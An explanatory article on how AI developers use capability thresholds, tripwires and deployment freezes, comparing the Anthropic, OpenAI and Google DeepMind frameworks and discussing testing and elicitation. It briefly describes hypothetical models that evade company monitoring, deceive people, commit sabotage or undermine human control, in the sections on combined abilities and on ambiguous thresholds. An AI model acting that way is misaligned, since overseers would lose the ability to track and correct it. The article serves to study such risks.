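# Capability thresholds that block or freeze AI deployment

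## Background: how a model's abilities came to decide its release

A capability gate is a rule that ties the release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to tests of what the model can do. If the tests show that the model is dangerously capable, for example that it can coach a novice through building a biological weapon, the developer may not release it until someone has shown that the release would be safe enough. AI companies began voluntarily adopting such rules in 2023.

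The rules apply to frontier models, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Such a model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and retrain it to undo those refusals.

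### How a model reaches its users

Developers have options between publishing a model in full and keeping it secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable weights and full openness.

In the most closed form of release, only the company's own staff and software agents use the model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) counts this as deployment too, since a company might set a powerful model to automate its own machine-learning research. A staged release may start with vetted partners. A paid programming interface lets customers build software on the model, and a public product such as a chat app opens it to everyone, but in both cases the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. The developer gives up that control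 when it releases the weights for download. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reserves the term "fully open" for releases that also include the source code and training data.

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can monitor how people use the model and cut off their access. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this "structured access", according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Nobody can effectively withdraw a model whose weights are public, because users copy and share it. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) conclude that the safety argument for an open release needs more foresight than the argument for a hosted one.

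### Why "the model cannot do it" expires

The simplest argument that a model is safe to release is that it is too weak to do harm. Goemans and colleagues call this an inability argument. They contrast it with a control argument (safeguards prevent a capable model from doing harm) and a trustworthiness argument (a capable model reliably behaves well). They wrote that developers in 2024 relied largely on inability arguments, whether or not they spelled them out.

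Clymer and colleagues describe how to argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. A red team, whose members play the attacker, works out how someone could cause one with an unrestricted copy of the model. The team then designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out the attack either. The model must still fail these tasks after testers train it specifically to do them. The argument also rests on two premises that are easy to overlook, that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers will be and that the model will keep failing for as long as it is in use, whatever people add to it.

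Results from 2026 show how such an argument can stop holding. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. The hardest, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

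A company might give customers wide access to its models on the ground that the models cannot break into a well-defended network without human help. AISI's test supports that argument for GPT-5.6 Sol but refutes it for GPT-6 Astra, even if the customers, filters and terms of use stay the same. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. It still refutes the company's argument, which was about what the model can do without safeguards. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". OpenAI had less reason to be surprised, because it wrote in August 2026 that it could not rule out Astra reaching the highest level on OpenAI's own scale of cyber capability.

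The premise can also fail without a new model, since better prompts, tools or further training may make an existing model more capable. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues that AI no longer has the stable, well-understood limitations it once had. Chris Painter is policy director of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), he said that for almost every threat, it was becoming harder to argue that models lacked the necessary abilities. METR had spent months devising AI research tasks that would take a skilled person a full working day, and language models already did about as well on them as people do in the first two hours.

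Developers then need a control or trustworthiness argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the stakes will be higher by then, because the models will be more dangerous.

### From test to decision

A gate is a way to plan for that moment. It starts from a capability threshold, an ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or must not be deployed. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the example of a model that can advise a malicious person well enough that they have a substantial chance, perhaps above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The imagined person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field.

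Nobody can test for this directly, since the experiment would involve making and releasing the weapon. Testers can have volunteers do comparable laboratory work with a harmless pathogen, which is slow and expensive, or they can put biology questions to the model, which is cheap and much further from the real thing. On tests like these the developer sets a tripwire, a result, fixed in advance, that sets off a response also fixed in advance. The tripwire sits some way below the threshold, so that the response begins when the dangerous ability is near and not when it has already arrived. That distance is the safety buffer. (Karnofsky applies the word "tripwire" to the dangerous ability itself. Separate names are useful, because a model can set off the alarm while it is still short of the ability.)

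The response takes effect at a deployment gate, which a model must pass before a given use may begin or continue. A model usually faces several gates because it serves several deployment classes, which are groups of uses with the same kind of users, access and safeguards. Denial by default is the rule that a model past a threshold stays out of use until someone shows that it is safe enough. A freeze is a temporary halt to one or more classes, and a standing freeze right is authority granted in advance to order a freeze without new approval.

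For the weapons example, the whole sequence would run as follows:

1. Before the model exists, the developer describes the threshold, fixes the tripwire and writes down the response.
2. Testers examine the finished model and try hard to draw out its best performance.
3. If the model stays below the tripwire, it may go out with ordinary safeguards, and the testers come back as it changes.
4. If the model reaches the tripwire, the developer treats it as past the threshold, and every deployment class is closed to it.
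5. The developer argues for one class at a time, for instance that vetted vaccine researchers could use the model under close monitoring. Whoever holds the decision accepts the argument or refuses it.
6. After release, a new test result or an incident may undo the argument. The holder of the freeze right then halts that class until a better argument exists.

The last step does not work on weights that people have already downloaded. Karnofsky therefore sees a case for a separate rule against ever releasing a model with the weapons ability as an open model. He leaves the question undecided because open models bring large benefits, and a risk that justifies tighter security on a closed model might not justify giving up those benefits.

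### Thresholds on computing power, capability and risk

A developer or regulator could base release decisions on something other than capability. Koessler and colleagues compare three possible criteria, which differ in how easy they are to measure and how closely they track harm.

Computing power is the easiest measure to use, because a developer knows roughly how many arithmetic operations a training run will take before it starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10²⁶. But computing power is a poor measure of danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that better algorithms let developers build high-risk systems with less computation than people once thought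 necessary, so a fixed threshold misses small dangerous models and includes large harmless ones. The report would use computing power only as a first filter, to identify models that need closer study.

A risk threshold directly limits what people care about, the likelihood and severity of harm. One for AI might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. Other industries already use such thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Aviation regulators can set their number because they have long records and understand well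 how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has neither long records nor well-understood failures, and Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of its risk highly unreliable. They also warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

A model's capability is easier to measure than its risk, and is a better indicator of danger than computing power. But it doesn't account for how many people would misuse the model, how able they are, or how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues think this can make capability thresholds too strict, because companies tend to ask whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe without asking how likely that is. Thresholds in different fields may also allow quite different amounts of risk without anyone intending it.

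They propose using risk to set the capability threshold, then basing release decisions on capability. A company or regulator first states how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and set the threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed that limit. The threshold still depends on unreliable risk estimates, but nobody has to produce a new one under commercial pressure each time a model is ready for release.

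The Forum, an industry body of leading developers, likewise calls capability thresholds an effective compromise and reports that they have become the most common kind of threshold. These thresholds bind the Forum's own members, but the independent researchers reach much the same conclusion. The Forum also describes a newer approach, taken by Meta, in which a developer starts from intolerable outcomes and tests whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one.

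### From scaling policies to if-then commitments

METR, then called ARC Evals, worked out the basic scheme in early 2023 with advisers including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published the first company version, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. It promised not to deploy a level 3 model that showed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse when expert red-teamers attacked it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment as perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

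METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's announcement, describes in general terms what such a policy should contain. A developer should state which dangerous abilities would exceed its present protections, what those protections are, how it will catch early warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can check all this. METR hoped to win over both people who feared AI greatly and people who thought worry premature. The policy adds little burden beyond testing if the dangerous abilities never appear, and it commits the developer in advance to stop if they do. Painter later said that such policies also lead companies to hire more security staff, because managers see that weak security could hold up the next model.

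METR did not expect voluntary policies to be enough. After some readers took the proposal as a substitute for regulation, METR edited the text in October 2023 to say that it was not one.

OpenAI followed later in 2023 with a rule close to denial by default, under which it could release only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after safeguards were applied. Google DeepMind published its framework in 2024 and left the choice of safeguards at each capability level to case-by-case judgment. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Mistral AI of France, Zhipu of China and the large American developers, had signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. Each company commits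 to set its own thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below them.

Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, described the general form in his Carnegie primer as "if-then commitments". A developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place. In December, Karnofsky (2024) observed in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that the companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they had chosen them.

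He acknowledged that testers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a given ability. He also acknowledged that the scheme is suited to sudden, preventable catastrophes but poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, and that voluntary promises will not, in the long run, stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Companies have since retreated from some of their commitments to pause.

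### A design assembled from parts

These pieces can be combined into a design with full denial by default and a standing right to freeze whole deployment classes, but no single published policy is known to contain all of it. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the widest survey, compares twelve company policies. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

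Amazon commits not to deploy a model that exceeds its thresholds without adequate safeguards. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to proceed only if the risks are acceptable under risk tiers they define themselves. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they name makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk, so the party that wants to release the model also decides whether to release it.

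Company policies only partly provide for a freeze. If Anthropic could not adequately protect a model already in use, version 2.2 of its policy provided for replacing it with a weaker one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that reviews AI companies' safety practices, found that xAI may temporarily shut systems down, but that bad test results do not automatically lead to a pause. METR's comparison predates the 2026 revisions, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy.

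## Choosing the capability threshold

A company that wants a gate must first decide which abilities should trigger it. It starts from a harm it fears and works back to something a test can measure.

### From a feared harm to a test result

Karnofsky's 2024 paper on tripwires illustrates the steps with an example about elections. The harm is that someone systematically manipulates a vote. The next step is a threat model, an account of who would cause the harm and how. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibited using their models for political persuasion, so the people most likely to use a highly persuasive model in a campaign would be those willing to break the rules or steal the weights. They would have an advantage over everyone who obeyed.

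That advantage matters only if the model can change far more votes per dollar than professional campaigners can with television advertisements and canvassers. Karnofsky describes this dangerous ability as "dramatically" increasing the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion. A developer that adopts the threshold must replace "dramatically" with a number. Karnofsky suggests illustrative figures, which the developer could adjust to the risk it will tolerate.

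Testers could then ask a persuasion expert to design the best AI-based campaign on some ballot question. They would randomly assign volunteers to that campaign or a traditional one, and compare how many planned votes each changes per dollar. They could check the resulting ratio against the number in the threshold. The ratio measures the original harm only indirectly, because volunteers may behave differently from voters, and testers still wouldn't know whether anyone would use the model to manipulate an election.

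With most catastrophic harms, testers cannot get even this close. Karnofsky proposes the "limit eval", the hardest test of an ability that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, that would be a laboratory trial with a harmless pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum describes a version in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without the model, so that testers can measure how much the model improves the novices' success.

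A limit eval also gives developers a target for designing cheaper proxy tests. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in practice, but testers would have no feasible way left to find out. Karnofsky thinks a developer should arguably then act as if there is a strong possibility that the model has the ability.

### Karnofsky's criteria and candidates

Karnofsky proposes five criteria for a good threshold:

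1. A plausible threat model connects the ability to a risk beyond those that society already faces.
2. Reducing the risk could take difficult safeguards. If cheap ones are enough, a developer can adopt them as soon as the risk looks plausible, and needs no if-then commitment.
3. Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
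4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a limit eval.
5. The ability might emerge relatively soon.

Fraud, for example, might fail the damage criterion because banks could improve detection after early incidents, before losses grew large enough to meet it. Karnofsky thought six abilities at least plausibly met all five criteria.

| Ability | Feared result | Limit eval |
|---|---|---|
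| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Many more people could carry out an attack | Novices do comparable laboratory work with a harmless substitute |
| Raising moderately funded state weapons programmes to the level of a top expert team of 2023 | More states secretly develop weapons of mass destruction | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts |
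| Raising a moderately funded state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Attacks on power and water plants, large thefts of secrets | Mid-level experts use the model to attack consenting partners |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws | More attacks than defenders can handle | Vulnerability researchers work with the model, and testers measure the gain |
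| Greatly increasing the effect of professional persuasion per dollar | Rule-breakers gain influence over elections | Randomized comparison with traditional campaigning |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | New risks appear faster than safeguards | Tasks from AI researchers' jobs, plus tracking of overall AI progress |

Karnofsky considered the case for a threshold on finding software flaws weaker than the case for some other candidates, but less than two years later OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had crossed a similar threshold.

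The threat model is not obvious, because software developers could use the same ability to find and repair flaws before attackers do, and an attacker needs much more than one flaw to do serious damage. Karnofsky is concerned about a model that hugely increases the supply of very valuable attack methods, including ones that work without any action by the victim. Defenders might then be unable to release repairs fast enough. A state that stole the model could also use it in secret.

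The safeguards would be difficult to build because state-backed groups would want the model. The developer would have to stop them from tricking it into helping them and from stealing its weights.

The estimate of damage is the weakest part of the case. The NotPetya attack of 2017 relied largely on two exploits (ways to use a flaw to break in) and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. If exploits like these became far more common and defenders could not compensate, annual damage could plausibly reach tens of billions of dollars. That would meet the lower of Karnofsky's two figures but might not meet the higher one. He also notes that damage from cyberattacks seemed to be falling over time.

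A limit eval is possible but awkward, because the threshold describes a rate of discovery far beyond that of human experts, so testers cannot simply compare the model with an expert. They could instead give the model to vulnerability researchers and see whether they find and exploit flaws much faster. Someone still has to decide how to count flaws, since one in a common operating system may matter more than a hundred in obscure programs. On timing, Karnofsky correctly thought that this kind of work suited large language models. The ability qualifies if a plausible estimate of the damage is enough.

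Karnofsky calls the list a sketch. He based it on rough estimates of damage and conversations with companies, government testers and subject experts. Nobody had yet published an in-depth threat model for these abilities. He disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, who is Anthropic's president.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its own five criteria for the risks that OpenAI tracks most closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so a cyberattack on the scale of NotPetya would not qualify by itself. Biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities meet the criteria. Persuasion is not among them, although OpenAI's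 *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

### How three companies word their thresholds

METR compared twelve company policies and lists capability thresholds first among their common elements. The companies are as varied as Nvidia, the South Korean internet company Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Three of the companies word their thresholds quite differently.

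#### OpenAI on cyberattacks

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws. OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model outside the company.

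A model is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate at that level.

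A hardened system is one whose owner has strengthened its defences, but OpenAI does not state how strong they must be, even though the difference between its two levels depends partly on the difference between "reasonably hardened" and "hardened". "Many" could mean three systems or thirty. To support the Critical rating for Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cited benchmark results and successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI chose the stricter reading of this evidence, since a company eager to avoid the Critical label could have argued that two systems are not many.

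#### Anthropic on chemical and biological weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has separate thresholds for known weapons and new ones. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with "serious potential" for catastrophic damage. Anthropic doesn't quantify either phrase, whereas Karnofsky's version of the threshold specified a budget, a period of months and a rough chance of success.

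Anthropic defines the threshold for novel weapons more precisely. It imagines a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. The model reaches the threshold if it lets such a team design and deploy a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, without recruiting a leading specialist the team would otherwise need, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. Anthropic's 2025 threshold was based on "substantially" improving the weapons development of moderately resourced states. The newer wording gives testers something definite to compare the model with, a scarce expert, but they still have to judge whether a model that does most of an expert's work can "functionally substitute" for the expert.

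Every threshold of this kind also needs a defined baseline, because it measures how much a model helps people beyond what they could do otherwise. Anthropic compares its model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. OpenAI's threshold for novices uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Fixing the baseline in the past prevents small increases from adding up unnoticed. If each company compared its new model with the previous one, every step could look small even as the total help became enormous.

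#### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in version 3.1, contains five Critical Capability Levels. Three concern misuse:

- **Weapons:** the model helps people with low to medium resources in reference scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, adding expected harm "at severe scale".
- **Cyber:** the model gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at that scale.
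- **Harmful manipulation:** the model can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with the same result. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory.

Expected harm combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so it depends on the number of attackers and the strength of their targets' defenses as well as on the model. Levels defined by expected harm are close to the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues thought too hard to estimate to use directly in release decisions. A test can show that a model writes working exploits, but someone must still estimate how much harm would follow. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

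In April 2026 the company added lower "Tracked Capability Levels", one of which covers weapons attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. These levels give the company an option between ordinary treatment and the full response, but it now has to interpret two boundaries.

#### Automated AI research

All three companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

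For the second route, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the normal rate. It compares the new rate with both the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

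Anthropic explains "double" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these gains have the same effect as a 9-fold increase in computing power. Doubling the rate of progress means making two such years of progress in one, which requires an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) because the gains multiply. An 18-fold increase would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast (log 18 ÷ log 9). Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

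The calculation is exact, but no one can observe the baseline once AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and wrote that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision dealt with a case in which AI dramatically speeds up progress while other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the doubling test, because the two effects might keep cancelling each other out. AI could therefore do a large share of the company's research without crossing the threshold, as long as it could not yet replace the whole research staff.

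OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI measures this speed by how long a generation's worth of improvement takes, such as the step from its o1 model to o3. Google DeepMind has one level for AI use that has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and another for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost. If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would meet Anthropic's numerical test and probably Google DeepMind's first level, but not OpenAI's test of speed.

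OpenAI calls its test of speed a lagging indicator. By the time the company has measured several months of rapid progress, the model responsible has been in use for those months. Anthropic can act earlier because its test includes acceleration the company expects, but the result then depends on a forecast.

### When a model lands near the line

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

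Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

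Anthropic responded by applying the stronger safeguards anyway. That works when a company is deciding about its own model, but Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and it found that its own uncertainty made its public case weak.

A developer can deal with the ambiguity by acting when it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026, when it could not yet rule out that the model was Critical. Similarly, a model reaches Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness when the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards.

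Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI was also preparing as though every new model could reach High, without waiting for evidence that it did. GPT-5 scored 27 percent on one hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later. Under this approach, some harmless models will face restrictions they don't need.

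### Precise thresholds against broad ones

More precise thresholds would leave less to argue about, but they can quickly become wrong, as Anthropic found. The first version of its policy, in 2023, set a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. A year later the company decided that the level of ability it had described did not justify the stronger safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks or be too strict, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

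A precise threshold can also be easy to game. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI companies (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Its logarithm is called the loss. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could monitor their models well enough. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

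A threshold based on pretraining loss is very exact, but a company could obey it and still make its models more capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders cannot compare the numbers.

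Ivanov estimated the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models with downloadable weights. Ivanov measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to place models and the difficulty of many benchmarks on a single scale. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If that held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if the limit left companies with no other way to improve their models.

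Broad thresholds avoid these problems, since a phrase like "significantly help" still applies when training methods change, but they are hard to enforce. An outsider who accuses a company of ignoring such a threshold has to win an argument about what "significantly" means, and the company usually holds most of the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that different developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would ultimately like third parties to decide whether each company's argument is adequate.

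A workable compromise is to keep the threshold broad and make the tests precise. The threshold describes the harm, the imagined user and a baseline from a stated date, and it rarely changes. Testers specify exactly which test results count as reaching it, and replace the tests as they go out of date. An outsider can then at least check whether a model reached the agreed result. The company could still weaken the tests whenever it replaces them, so the compromise works better if someone else must approve the replacements.

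### Tools, users and the number of copies

A threshold can also be too narrow if it describes only a model working alone. Google DeepMind expects AI research to accelerate because of "systems of models integrated with workflows" rather than any single model. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity explicitly covers a model with tools, and its Critical level for biology includes a model that can engineer a threat from start to finish when connected to laboratory equipment. Without such wording, a company could test a model that only answers questions, find it safe, and later connect it to equipment that makes it dangerous.

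The kind and number of users matter as well. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons concerns people with modest skills, and its threat model assumes that many of them gain access to an unguarded model. A jailbreak that spreads online is therefore a bigger concern than theft of the model's weights. For novel weapons, the threat could come from a single well-funded team. A threshold that left out the user would treat these two situations alike, although they call for different safeguards.

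An ability that is ordinary in one copy of a model can have extraordinary effects when a company runs many copies at once. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the top research teams at the leading companies each had at most a few hundred people. A model that could replace one of those researchers could amount to hundreds of thousands of additional researchers. Testing one copy on one task does not measure this combined effect. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for automated research partly account for it, since they compare the model with whole teams and consider cost.

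Abilities can also combine across categories. OpenAI notes that a model skilled at hacking and able to work for long periods without direction might evade the company's monitoring, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. Separate thresholds for each ability could miss this, so OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model with long-range autonomy reaches the High or Critical threshold in any tracked category.

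Anthropic's policy goes furthest in this direction, with a threshold that depends partly on how people use the AI. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting on their own and deceiving people, so that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. A model could cross that threshold without any change to its weights if a company gave it more access or came to depend on it more. The company would therefore need to reassess the model whenever it expanded the model's role, even without a new release.

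## Testing whether a model has crossed the threshold

Thorough testing is slow and expensive, so developers start with cheap tests and run expensive ones only on models that do well. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies some way behind the leaders, shows how this can work.

### From quick screens to trials with people

The first tests are automated benchmarks, sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. Some in METR's template measure general ability in mathematics or programming. Others are closer to the feared harm, such as questions about laboratory protocols. For each benchmark, the developer sets a cutoff well below the scores of human experts and the leading models of early 2024. A model that scores below every cutoff needs no further testing, unless the developer trained it specially on chemical or biological data.

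A low score is fairly good evidence of safety, because a model that cannot answer questions about a protocol is unlikely to guide a novice through it. Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests, and the company found that high scores were much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous.

Models that do well on the screens go to human specialists. Testers try to show that the model fails harder proxy tasks even with a lot of help. Virologists or professional hackers may also red-team the model to see how far it can help them get toward a harmful goal. One clear success can be enough to show that the ability exists. A failure is harder to interpret, because the experts may have run out of time or missed an approach that an attacker would find. They can also misjudge how useful the model would be to other people, since an expert will notice a wrong answer that a novice would follow.

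An uplift trial compares how well people do on a safe version of a harmful task with and without the model. It comes closest to measuring the harm itself, but the result applies only to the models and participants in the trial.

METR's template requires a new full evaluation whenever a model is trained with at least four times the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the last fully evaluated model. It also requires one every six months, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models.

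### Elicitation

Each of these tests measures only what the testers manage to draw out of the model. Drawing out its full ability is called elicitation. Under METR's template, testers should make the kind of effort that a malicious person with the model's weights and code might make. That can include training the model further on harmful tasks, finding the best prompts, connecting it to useful tools and having several copies work together. If testers skip these steps, a dangerous model may score low and look safe.

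*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's test result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Someone with better software, more computing power or different ideas about the model's strengths may get more out of it. The paper therefore argues that a developer can reasonably restrict access to a model even if its own tests found nothing alarming. It also recommends especially careful elicitation before a developer releases a model's weights, since the developer cannot control the model afterwards.

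In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested a simple kind of elicitation by giving models far larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and letting them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Even so, a developer with a ten-point safety buffer on a similar test could lose all of it by setting the token budget too low.

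Larger token budgets hardly improved scores on a medical benchmark or on two software engineering benchmarks where testers already allow millions of tokens. But on 71 hacking exercises, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Those scores are only lower bounds, and the testers don't know how far the models' true ability exceeds them. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally reach higher scores when given large budgets, so a small fixed budget may hide much of the progress between generations.

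They recommend reporting a model's score across a range of budgets. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues more broadly that a claim about what a model can do applies only to the configuration tested unless it includes an account of the elicitation. OpenAI notes that performance also depends on the "harness", the surrounding software that gives a model its tools and helps it keep track of its work.

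### How much a run of failures can rule out

Suppose that a model attempts a dangerous task 20 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, testers reject any value of *p* that would make such a run less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they cannot reject is:

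*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 14 percent. A model that succeeds on average once in every eight attempts would still fail all 20 about 7 percent of the time.

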